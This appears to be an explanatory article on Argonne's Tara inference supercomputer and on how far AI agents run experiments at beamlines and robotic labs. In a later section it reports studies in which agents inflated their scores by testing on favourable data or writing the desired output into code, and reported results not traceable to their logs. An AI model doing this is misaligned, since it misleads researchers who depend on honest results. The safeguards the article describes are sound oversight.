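Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York has run a similar experiment with its own hard X-ray nanoprobe. The laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026) describes how the system surveyed a complex sample, identified interesting areas in the images and selected them for detailed scans, all without human intervention. The Argonne agent followed a path towards one target, whereas the Brookhaven system can examine a large area for hours and collect detailed data only where it seems worthwhile. Daniel Allan, who leads data engineering at Brookhaven's X-ray source, said that conventional methods could not do this "effectively and reliably".

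In a separate test, Brookhaven reconstructed 200 ptychographic images per second, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. If each image corresponds to one scattering pattern, the 800 patterns in the earlier example would take four seconds instead of at least 13 minutes. Brookhaven had already been working with NVIDIA on fast reconstruction at the same instrument. *X-ray Ptychography at the Edge* (Gao, Karakuzu and colleagues, 2025) describes that work, which placed the GPUs at the beamline and so avoids sending the raw data to a distant supercomputer.

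## November 2026: Tara's hardware and what it adds

In its November 18 release, "Argonne expands scientific computing resources for DOE's Genesis Mission", Argonne presented Tara as an addition to the ALCF Inference Service. Targeted News Service carried the release. The SC26 supercomputing conference was running in nearby Chicago that week and drew more than 23,000 people, according to Lockwood.

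ALCF had been preparing for this for months. Its earlier user guide, *Inference Endpoints*, marks a cluster of Grace Hopper superchips (GH200), probably Tara, as "Coming Soon". Training slides from August by Argonne National Laboratory (2026) then list Tara's 672 nodes as inference hardware, alongside Sophia, Metis and Minerva.

### From one superchip to 672 nodes

In each superchip, the Grace processor has 72 cores and runs the operating system and the serving software, while the Hopper GPU does nearly all the arithmetic. Grace and Hopper each have their own memory. In JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 23,536 of these superchips, Grace has 120 gigabytes and Hopper has 96, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026).

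The link between the processor and GPU in a superchip is seven times as fast as the standard connection used in most servers, which carries about 64 gigabytes per second each way in its common current version. The two chips also share one set of memory addresses, so the GPU can read the processor's memory directly. The speeds below are for JUPITER, and the ones within a node come partly from *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* (2026). Tara's should be similar, because it also has four superchips per node.

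| Path | Gigabytes per second |
|---|---|
| GPU to its own memory | about 4,000 |
| Processor to its own memory | up to 500 |
| GPU to the processor on the same superchip | 450 each way |
| GPU to another GPU in the same node | 150 each way |
| One network link to other nodes | 25 each way |

Data therefore moves 160 times as fast between a GPU and its own memory as over a network link. A model runs best if it fits on one GPU, and next best if it fits in one node.

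Tara has 672 nodes with four superchips each, for a total of 2,688, the number in DonanımHaber's headline. The August slides identify the hardware as HPE's EX254n, a blade (a thin tray of electronics that slides into a cabinet). CSCS, the centre that runs Switzerland's main supercomputer, Alps, says in *Alps Hardware* that each Alps blade has two Grace Hopper nodes. If Tara uses the same arrangement, it has 336 blades. According to HPE, an EX4000 cabinet has eight chassis with eight blade slots each, so Tara would need at least six cabinets, compared with Aurora's 166.

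Tara's six densely packed cabinets produce a lot of heat. Los Alamos National Laboratory has a machine built from the same blades, and TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists its power draw as 1.66 megawatts. Scaled up to Tara's size, that is about 1.9 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of 1,500 American homes. Each cabinet would draw more than 300 kilowatts, which produces too much heat for moving air to carry away. According to HPE, the EX4000 cabinet has no fans, and liquid flowing past the components removes the heat.

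The network is almost certainly HPE's Slingshot. The cabinet has slots for Slingshot switches, and the Los Alamos machine and Alps both use the current version, Slingshot-11.

Tara may rely on the disk storage systems that ALCF's other machines share. The largest of these, Eagle and Grand, each hold 100 petabytes and deliver 650 gigabytes per second, according to ALCF. At that rate, filling all of Tara's GPU memory from one of them would take at least six and a half minutes, which would matter mainly after a full restart.

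### Is the memory increase really a hundredfold?

NVIDIA sells the GH200 with either 96 or 144 gigabytes of GPU memory. The August slides are consistent with the 96-gigabyte version, which JUPITER also uses. That version would give Tara 258 terabytes of GPU memory in total, compared with 387 for the larger one.

Argonne gave no starting point for the "hundredfold increase in GPU memory" in its release, and the ratio depends heavily on which older machines one counts:

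| GPU memory before Tara | Amount | Tara with 96 GB per GPU | Tara with 144 GB per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia's ten reserved nodes | 3.2 TB | 81 times as much | 121 times |
| All of Sophia | 8.32 TB | 31 times | 47 times |
| The ten nodes plus Minerva | 14.7 TB | 18 times | 26 times |

Argonne most likely compared Tara with the ten reserved nodes and rounded 81 up to a hundred. An exact hundredfold increase would need a starting point of about 2.6 terabytes, or eight Sophia nodes, so Argonne may instead have counted fewer nodes than the user guide does.

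Comparing Tara with the reserved nodes is reasonable, because the service could not normally use the rest of Sophia. Leaving out Minerva is harder to justify if it was already answering requests when Tara joined. Metis does not belong in the table, because its chips are not GPUs. These ratios hold only if the service gets all of Tara. Simulations may take some of the nodes, since Argonne described the planned machine in October 2025 as an "integrated AI-HPC environment" (HPC stands for high-performance computing).

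The service gains a great deal of capacity by any of these measures. But "hundredfold" refers only to one kind of memory on one set of machines, and it does not mean that a researcher gets answers a hundred times faster.

### What fits on two nodes

Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion parameters, is a useful test because it is slightly too big for one Tara node, assuming each GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory.

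1. **Parameters.** At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the model takes up 405 gigabytes. A node has 384, so the model needs two nodes with 768 gigabytes between them. That leaves 363.
2. **Context.** The context is all the text the model is working from, including what it has written so far. To avoid processing all of it again for every new token, the model stores some intermediate results for each token. It has 126 layers, and each layer stores eight "keys" and eight "values", which are lists of 128 numbers. That makes 258,048 numbers per token. At two bytes each, they take up 0.52 megabytes.
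3. **A full context.** The model can handle up to 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel. Storing the results for all of them takes 68 gigabytes.
4. **Number of users.** The remaining 363 gigabytes have room for five full contexts. In practice it would probably be four, because the serving engine vLLM normally leaves about a tenth of the GPU memory free.

The same 363 gigabytes could hold about 700 requests of 1,000 tokens each, such as a chemist's questions about single paragraphs. One agent with a full context takes up as much memory as 131 of those requests, which is why even a few agents need so much more hardware than people typing questions.

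If Tara ran only this model, it could hold 336 copies and 1,680 full contexts. Sophia's ten reserved nodes could hold five copies and 15 full contexts, so Tara could serve 112 times as many agents of this kind. This gain is larger than the 81-fold increase in memory because each copy's parameters take up a smaller share of the memory on two Tara nodes than on two Sophia nodes.

Agents may also benefit from the fast link to the processor. An agent that starts a simulation might wait an hour for the result, and during that time its unused context takes up GPU memory. The serving software could move the context to the processors' memory and bring it back when the simulation ends. Moving a full context of 68 gigabytes, spread over eight superchips, would take about a fiftieth of a second. If the software deleted the context instead, the GPUs would have to process the whole text again, which would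 take around ten seconds even at peak speed. The processors on two nodes have room for about 14 full contexts, minus whatever memory the operating system and other software need.

### Keeping every model loaded

Researchers who use less popular models may benefit most from Tara's memory, which could spare them the cold starts they faced on Sophia. ALCF (2025) listed 31 models on Sophia in November 2025, and the service later offered about 35.

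Tara has room to keep every model in the catalogue loaded. Even at 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs three nodes, so fifty models of that size would need 150, less than a quarter of the machine. Most are far smaller. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter fits on a single GPU with 26 gigabytes left over.

ALCF could use the rest for extra copies of popular models, or for custom models that only one laboratory uses. Keeping a specialised model loaded for a team that needs it twice a week is hard to justify on a small service, but a model on one GPU takes up less than 0.04% of Tara.

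### Why memory speed limits writing speed

For each token that a language model writes, the GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory. If one Tara GPU runs a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, it must read 70 gigabytes per token. On a test machine at Durham University in England, a GH200 read 3,500 gigabytes per second, according to SHAREing's *COSMA GH200*. At that speed, the model can write at most 50 tokens per second.

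The arithmetic takes much less time. Each parameter needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of 140 billion. A Hopper GPU can do nearly 2 million billion 8-bit operations per second, so it could finish them in 0.07 milliseconds. It spends more than 99% of its time waiting for data, and a GPU with twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory would generate tokens no faster.

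Serving many people at once makes better use of the GPU, because each time it reads a block of parameters, it can use them to calculate the next token for every request in progress. With ten short requests, the model could write nearly 500 tokens per second in total, still close to 50 for each person. The number of requests the GPU can handle together depends on how many contexts fit in memory, so extra memory raises the total output but doesn't speed up a single answer.

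Long contexts slow the model down because the GPUs have to read them, along with the parameters, for every token. In the two-node example, each of the eight GPUs holds about 51 gigabytes of parameters and can read them in 14 milliseconds, which allows up to 69 tokens per second. With five full contexts, each GPU reads 93 gigabytes in total, and the speed drops to about 38 tokens per second for each agent. An agent that makes 50 requests and writes 500 tokens each time would wait at least 11 minutes instead of six.

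These are best cases, partly because they ignore the network. When eight GPUs, four in each of two nodes, share every layer of the model, they have to combine their partial results twice per layer, or 252 times per token. Alternatively, one node can hold the first 63 layers and the other node the rest. The nodes then exchange data only once per token in each direction, but each is idle while the other works unless it has other requests to process. For a single request, that roughly halves the maximum speed.

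Many newer models avoid part of this problem by using only some of their parameters for each token. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, a family of models the service offers, has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion per token. The GPU memory still has to hold all 117 billion, because the next token may need different ones. For such models, a large memory matters more than a fast one, at least when there are few users. With many requests at once, the GPU reads most of the parameters anyway.

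Tara's total capacity far exceeds past demand. If each Tara node only matched a Sophia node in the developers' test of Llama 3.3 70B, the whole machine would generate about 1.1 million tokens per second. Agents will raise demand, but they would have to raise it to several thousand times its average up to December 2025 for text generation alone to use Tara's full capacity.

### Tara's speed next to other machines

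TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Linpack is a poor guide to inference, but it gives a fair idea of how Tara would compare with other supercomputers at simulation. Tara's score can be estimated from three computers with the same superchips.

| Machine | GH200 superchips | 64-bit speed | The same speed per chip on Tara |
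|---|---|---|---|
| Alps (Switzerland) | 10,752 | 434 petaflops | 109 petaflops |
| Los Alamos machine | about 2,360 | 98.5 petaflops | 112 petaflops |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 23,536 | 1,000 petaflops | 114 petaflops |

The figures for Alps come from *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). The number of superchips at Los Alamos is an estimate based on the TOP500 entry, which seems to count 204 cores per superchip: 72 in the processor and 132 blocks of circuits in the GPU.

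The Los Alamos machine ranked 19th in June 2025. A score of about 110 petaflops would have put Tara just ahead of it. By November 2026 the same score would probably have ranked lower, since new machines join the list every six months.

Peak speeds are higher than Linpack results because no real program keeps every circuit busy. Tara's 64-bit peak should be about 0.15 exaflops, roughly a thirteenth of Aurora's 2 exaflops. Aurora has about 32 times as much GPU memory, over 8,000 terabytes. Aurora could in principle run a far larger inference service than Tara, but that would take nodes away from the simulations in its queue.

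Comparing Tara with Equinox takes more care. NVIDIA gives a combined speed of 2,200 exaflops for Equinox and Solstice, almost certainly in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, as HotHardware noted. That is 20 petaflops for each of their 110,000 GPUs. Minerva's Blackwell GPUs have a listed peak of 18 petaflops at 4 bits and 9 at 8 bits, so NVIDIA's figure is almost certainly for 4 bits.

Equinox's share would then be 200 exaflops at 4 bits, or about 100 at 8 bits. Counted the same way, Tara reaches about 10.6 exaflops at 8 bits. The figures for both machines assume sparsity, a shortcut that lets a GPU skip half the multiplications if developers have set enough of the model's parameters to zero. Few language models use it, so the usable peak on both machines is about half as high.

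Equinox would therefore have more than nine times Tara's 8-bit speed, but it would probably be closer to seven times as fast at writing text. If it uses the same GPUs as Minerva, it will have about seven times Tara's total GPU memory and memory bandwidth. Argonne says Equinox will go into the existing ALCF building.

### Why choose an older generation of chip?

Blackwell GPUs were already on the market when Argonne announced Tara in October 2025, and Argonne chose them for its other large machines. They are better for inference than Tara's GPUs. Each Blackwell GPU in Minerva has 180 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice as much as one of Tara's, and reads it about twice as fast. A single Minerva node, with eight GPUs, could hold Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits along with 15 full contexts. Tara needs two nodes, with the same total number of GPUs, to hold the model and five full contexts.

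Blackwell can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper cannot. This difference matters less because software can store the parameters at 4 bits on a Hopper GPU and expand them just before each calculation. The GPU then reads half as much data as it would at 8 bits, and reading takes most of the time. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 405B would fit on a single Tara node, though its answers might be slightly worse.

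Hopper has one clear technical advantage over Blackwell, faster 64-bit arithmetic. Judging by the TOP500 entry for Los Alamos, a GH200 has a 64-bit peak of about 55 teraflops (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop). An original Blackwell GPU has a little under 40, and the newer Blackwell Ultra has little more than one, because NVIDIA used the space on the chip for AI arithmetic. HotHardware noted that NVIDIA had not specified whether Equinox and Solstice would use the original Blackwell or Blackwell Ultra. If Equinox gets Blackwell Ultra, Tara will be roughly ten times faster at ordinary 64-bit simulation, despite having about a quarter as many GPUs.

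This fits the original plan for a machine that combines inference with scientific computing. An agent could run on one Tara node and start a small molecular simulation on another, without waiting in Aurora's queue. But if Tara spends nearly all its time on language-model inference, its 64-bit circuits will mostly go unused.

Price and delivery may have mattered more. AI companies were competing for Blackwell chips when Argonne was buying, so an older generation was probably cheaper and easier to get. Tara's price hasn't been published, so outsiders can't check whether any discount made up for the lower performance and the extra electricity per token.

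Argonne also got a design that other centres had already tested at large scale. Alps has four times as many superchips as Tara, and its operators used them to train Apertus, a large language model. Their experience is useful because Grace is an Arm processor, unlike the processors in Sophia and Minerva. Some scientific software must be changed to run on Arm.

Argonne's choice also matches a trend that at least one analyst saw at SC26. In *SC26*, Burke (2026) argued that buyers of AI systems for science were moving towards "right-sized" machines, because scientific problems are often narrow and the largest data centres are hard to build. This argument fits a facility whose users mostly run models of moderate size, but it is less convincing for agents that need the largest open-weight models and very long contexts. Minerva's eight nodes suit those agents better, but users have only 64 GPUs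 to share.

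## How much of an experiment the agents run by themselves

In its release on Tara, Argonne promised only tools for automating workflows. DonanımHaber went further and claimed that the supercomputer would let AI agents run experiments autonomously.

Whether the stronger claim holds depends on what counts as running an experiment. Someone has to choose a question, plan how to answer it, operate the equipment, judge the result and decide what to do next. In the work with ChemGraph, the materials agents and the X-ray microscope, agents took over some of these stages and people did the rest.

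### Who did what in the Argonne cases

| Stage | Chemistry (ChemGraph) | Materials agents | X-ray trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | person | person | people |
| Planning | agent, but the person named the simulation method | agents, using procedures that experts wrote | people set the task, agent planned the search |
| Operating the equipment | no equipment; agent ran simulations | no equipment; agents ran simulations | agent, with human approval for riskier steps |
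| Judging the result | people, with a scoring program in the tests | agents during the run, experts afterwards | AI models made and labelled the images, agent recognised the boundary |
| Deciding what comes next | person | agents within a procedure, then a person | agent for each scan, then people |
| Computers | Aurora for simulations; mostly OpenAI's and Anthropic's for the language models | a cluster at Argonne or a local machine for simulations; OpenAI's for the vision models | ALCF Inference Service for SAM 3; unknown for the rest |

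People chose the question in every case, and only the X-ray trial involved a physical instrument. The last stage can mean choosing the next measurement or choosing the next question. The X-ray agent chose where to scan next, but there is no sign that it chose what to study after it found the boundary.

All of this work came before Tara's launch. When the inference service opened in May, ExecutiveGov listed Tara among the machines that would join later. The press claim is therefore a prediction about what researchers will do with Tara, based on what they have done with other computers.

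Other laboratories divide the work in much the same way. Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026) describes a system that aligns samples and operates X-ray equipment while researchers ask the questions and design the experiments. Some "autonomous experiments" use only simulated equipment. In *AI Agents for Enabling Autonomous Experiments*, researchers at Oak Ridge tested 3D-printing agents on a simulated version of their manufacturing facility.

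Software can also decide when to end an experiment. *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026) describes a microscope that measures how a material responds to voltage. After each measurement, the system can take another one, scan a new area, change the measurement procedure or end the experiment. It makes more decisions than a system that only chooses the next position, but it still works within an experiment that people designed.

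*Agentic Discovery* (2025) listed five tasks that still required human experts: proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, writing programs, obtaining resources and interpreting results. Agents at Berkeley and Brookhaven now write the code for experiments on real instruments, so writing programs no longer requires an expert, but the other four tasks have changed less.

### What Tara does while an agent works

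If the X-ray agent used a language model on Tara, the agent software would send the model the goal, the results so far and a list of tools. Tara would compute a reply, perhaps a tool call to move the microscope five micrometres to the left. The agent software would check whether the call needed a person's approval. The instrument's control software would then check the new position against the instrument's limits and drive the motors.

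Tara's role ends when it returns the model's reply. Another computer running the same model would produce much the same text, and the agent would have the same tools and permissions. A faster machine shortens the wait between steps, but it doesn't give the agent control of any more instruments.

A single agent doesn't need a supercomputer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's agent for its X-ray source uses models running on one server, which has the same generation of NVIDIA chip as Tara, or models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tara's advantage is that it can serve a great many agents at once, including ones that use models or data a laboratory wants to keep on its own machines.

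Agents' ability to work by themselves matters most for simulations. Ian Foster, who heads data science at Argonne, pointed out in the laboratory's *Inside Argonne's push toward autonomous scientific discovery* that a human can't run 1,000 experiments at once, though he thought the field was still in its early stages. A thousand agents can run a thousand simulations if they have enough computing time, but at a beamline they would all have to share one X-ray beam and usually one sample. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* that dividing the work well matters more at a beamline than the number of agents.

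### Berkeley's agent for the Advanced Light Source

The Advanced Light Source is an X-ray source at Berkeley with more than 40 beamlines. Its staff run it through over 230,000 control channels, each reading or setting one value, such as a temperature or a magnet's position. For an unusual test, someone normally has to find the right channels and write a program. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, the Accelerator Assistant, that finds the channels and writes the program.

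In the main example, a user wanted to know whether certain magnets affected the size of the electron beam. The magnets sit in pairs with an adjustable gap between them. The user wanted to know, specifically, whether the beam would be the same size at a given gap when the gap was closing as when it was opening. A difference would mean that the beam's size depended on the magnets' earlier positions, an effect called hysteresis.

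The agent looked up the largest and smallest gap each device had used in the previous three days. It then wrote a program to move each device through 30 settings and back, waiting five seconds at each setting before measuring the beam five times. The graphs it drew showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists had expected.

The user had specified nearly all of this in the request, including the 30 settings, the five-second wait and the type of graph. The agent turned that plan into working code and ran it, which is useful because people who know exactly what they want to measure can still spend an afternoon finding channels and debugging a script.

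Hellert and colleagues estimate that the agent cut preparation time by a factor of about 100, from several hours to a few minutes. The manual figure is the typical time for such work, and they did not report timing an expert against the agent. The measurement itself still took about an hour. If preparation fell from five hours to three minutes, the whole job would take just over one hour instead of six, making it nearly six times faster.

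The Accelerator Assistant must write a complete plan before it calls any tool, so an operator can inspect the steps and how they depend on one another. It can read data freely but needs an operator's approval to change anything in the control system. Its programs run in isolated software containers and leave a record of the code and results. Osprey, the framework behind the agent, can also block particular channels or restrict them to a safe range.

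Berkeley Lab's *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments* calls Osprey capable of "autonomously conducting" experiments, but a person must approve every program that moves the magnets. "Autonomous" here seems to mean that nobody has to write code or carry out the steps by hand. The same page reports that other accelerators, fusion facilities and astronomical observatories are adopting Osprey.

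### Fifty hours with a team of agents at Brookhaven

Luthra and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about who makes the decisions. They ran three X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, totalling more than 50 active hours. One scientist worked with a team of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code, and the researchers kept every message between the scientist and the agents. A lead agent assigned the work, and others operated the beamline, analysed data, set up the search and drew live maps.

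The samples were thin films of tiny crystals that pack together in regular patterns. In one sample, some rod-shaped crystals lay flat in layers and others stood upright in a hexagonal arrangement. The team wanted to map where each pattern occurred and which way the rods pointed.

A statistical program called gpCAM, rather than the language models, chose the individual measurement positions. It estimated what the X-rays would show at places the team had not measured, and how uncertain each estimate was. It could then choose a spot that looked promising or one where its estimate was very uncertain. The agents configured this program and rewrote parts of the surrounding code when the scientist's aims changed.

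Setting up a basic experiment of this type used to take about six hours and three experts, in measurement, analysis and optimisation. With the agents, one scientist needed around two hours, and Luthra and colleagues estimate that a basic setup would now take one hour. When the scientist asked for a change to the search, such as a new objective, the first measurement under the new settings came a median of 22 minutes later. Before the agents, complex changes sometimes had to be put off for months, until the next visit.

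The scientist was still busy, making 226 decisions that the agents carried out by changing code, or about one every 13 minutes if the experiments lasted exactly 50 hours. The lead agent proposed about half of the ideas, and the scientist proposed a fifth. But when one participant decided on another's idea, the scientist made the decision slightly more than half the time. The scientist's ideas were also more likely to lead to a change in the code.

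The scientist caught errors that the agents' own checks had missed. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the steps between measurements could be as short as 0.01 millimetres, but the scientist saw on the map that all the points still lay on a grid with 0.05-millimetre spacing. Another part of the program was ignoring the correct setting. The scientist also noticed when the search drifted towards the hexagonal pattern instead of the layered one, and when the analysis reported directions for places with no real signal.

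The agents also corrected the scientist, catching a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. Overall, 59% to 68% of corrections involved more than one participant in making, finding or fixing the error.

One exchange came closer to discovery. The scientist noticed what looked like an extra peak in one measurement and asked about it, and the agents did most of the work from there. An agent's first program missed the peak, but the agent then examined a graph, wrote a better program and located it. The team then used the peak to guide the search.

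The exact percentages are less reliable than the examples. A language model from Anthropic sorted the messages and traced the decisions, and one human checker confirmed 62% to 86% of the chains of events in the samples. Two OpenAI models confirmed a larger share. All three experiments involved the same scientist and beamline, and a more passive user might have let more errors through.

A stronger model could take over some of the scientist's part, but agents still have trouble checking their own work. Luthra and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which agents built on leading models wrote papers on open research problems. Most of the papers reported results that could not be traced to the logs of the work. Audits of the agents' work found that they checked their own results too leniently and returned to earlier steps too rarely. The study looked at written papers, so its findings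 may not fully apply to a beamline, where a scientist can compare the agents' claims with live measurements.

### The A-Lab and its 41 new materials

The A-Lab at Berkeley goes further than any of the Argonne cases because its robots make the samples. They mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Software interprets each result and proposes the next attempt.

In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. This became one of the best-known claims for autonomous science, but within weeks chemists began to question whether the compounds were new.

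Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues concluded in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray data often fitted the measurements poorly and that the predictions had neglected disorder.

Suppose a computer predicts a crystal in which two metals alternate in a fixed pattern. If the metals in the real sample are scattered at random over the same positions, the sample may be a known compound. The two versions produce similar X-ray patterns, and the ordered one may differ only by a few weak peaks. A program testing for the ordered crystal can report a match without checking properly for those peaks.

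Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, and his colleagues accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data more carefully, but said the paper's purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This defence is reasonable for the robots' work, since they made dozens of samples with little human help, but weaker for the claim that the materials were new, which depended on judging the results correctly. By January 2026, *Nature* had corrected the paper.

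The dispute shows that speed doesn't make up for poor judgement. When one program analyses every sample, it can make the same mistake on all of them, and making more samples won't reveal it. Someone has to check the results another way, such as with a careful manual fit or a different kind of measurement.

### Jams, spills and calls at night

The robots also need help with simpler problems. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that work at the A-Lab stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and that the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, looks through the laboratory's cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem remotely.

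Equipment designed for people also causes trouble. Early on, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button. Even a step that a person would hardly notice needs hardware, however good the language model is.

Sisson reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. That figure presumably applies when everything is running, so an overnight jam could wipe out much of that night's advantage if nobody responded. People still maintain the machines, set the direction of research and decide what to test next.

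### What can go wrong, and what stops it

A mistake in a simulation usually wastes only computing time, but a mistake at an X-ray source can ruin a sample, because X-rays can change the material they pass through. Luthra and colleagues note that a sample may change irreversibly during measurement, so researchers can't always go back and try a different approach. If an agent spends too long on the wrong spot, it may destroy what the team wanted to measure.

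Wasted beam time is a more ordinary risk. An agent can follow every safety rule and still spend hours scanning the wrong region. Mistakes in controlling the accelerator affect more people. At the Advanced Light Source, any interruption of the beam typically means losing at least 30 minutes, and sometimes several hours. If 40 beamlines were in use, a 30-minute loss would add up to 20 hours of beam time.

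Wrong results that look plausible are harder to prevent, as the A-Lab showed. Agents may also have an incentive to produce them. In another study that Luthra and colleagues cite, agents had to improve scientific AI models and could score their own work. Some inflated their results by testing on a favourable part of the data or writing the desired output into the program. The researchers then had a separate agent do the scoring and another audit the record.

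Chemical synthesis adds the risk of injury. ChemGraph can calculate the energy of a reaction without anyone mixing the chemicals, but a robot that followed a bad plan could overheat a mixture or combine substances that release toxic gas, even though each instruction might look harmless by itself. None of the agents in the Argonne table handled chemicals, so their results are no evidence that such work would be safe. This problem could arise in Argonne's three robotic laboratories, which are for chemistry, materials science and bioscience.

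The laboratories mostly combine human approval with fixed limits. In the X-ray trial, the agent could perform low-risk operations by itself but had to ask for approval before performing others. According to Du and colleagues, EAA, the earlier Argonne agent, can't move a motor outside its set range. At Brookhaven, the agents reached the beamline through a separate program that someone could stop at any time.

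Approval works only if the person understands what they are approving. At Berkeley, one program could move about ten devices through 60 settings each, so a single approval would presumably cover about 600 movements. An operator can check that a program like this stays within safe values, but may not notice that it measures the wrong thing. If an agent asked about every movement instead, people would probably start approving without checking.

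Fixed limits work even when nobody is paying attention, but they cover only dangers that somebody anticipated. They can keep a motor from hitting a detector, but they don't prevent scans that aren't worth doing. The agents at Brookhaven relied on a scientist who watched the maps to judge whether a scan was worthwhile.

*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) found that benchmarks can help qualify an agent before an experiment, but good results don't necessarily extend to tasks the agent has not seen. A laboratory might therefore let an agent work alone on a familiar type of sample but require more approvals for a new one.

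### The October 2026 robotics awards

Most of the agents in this field still depend on people to prepare samples, load them and clear up afterwards. On October 8, 2026, the Department of Energy chose four projects to automate more of this physical work. *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) says the department wants the projects to produce software, robot skills and tests that other laboratories can reuse, not just four impressive demonstrations.

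Argonne leads MAESTRO, which will build a central place to try out robots and several testing sites in working laboratories. Its robots should improve with experience and apply what they learn to other instruments. For instance, a robot that can load a sample holder at one beamline should not need completely new programming for a slightly different holder at another. MAESTRO also includes agents to coordinate the work, and Argonne could run their language models on Tara.

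Brookhaven's DART project comes closest to addressing the A-Lab dispute. It will test whether a robot's work is scientifically valid as well as whether the robot completed the movement. For example, a robot might put a sample in a furnace and take it out on time but still produce the wrong material. The team will use deliberately difficult simulations to look for weaknesses and compile a verified catalogue of failures.

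Oak Ridge leads TRACE, which will connect robots, instruments, agents and computers through standard interfaces. Each component will have a precise description of what it can do, so a laboratory should be able to replace one robot without rebuilding all the software. TRACE will also record experiments from start to finish and develop tests that other groups can repeat.

SPIRE, led by SLAC in California, will combine sample handling with the control of detectors and accelerators at X-ray and electron facilities. Some of its decisions can take hours, long enough for an agent to consult a large model on a distant machine, but others must be made within microseconds. A 70-billion-parameter model on one of Tara's GPUs needs at least 20 milliseconds (20,000 microseconds) to generate a single token, so the fastest decisions will have to come from much simpler programs in or beside the detector.
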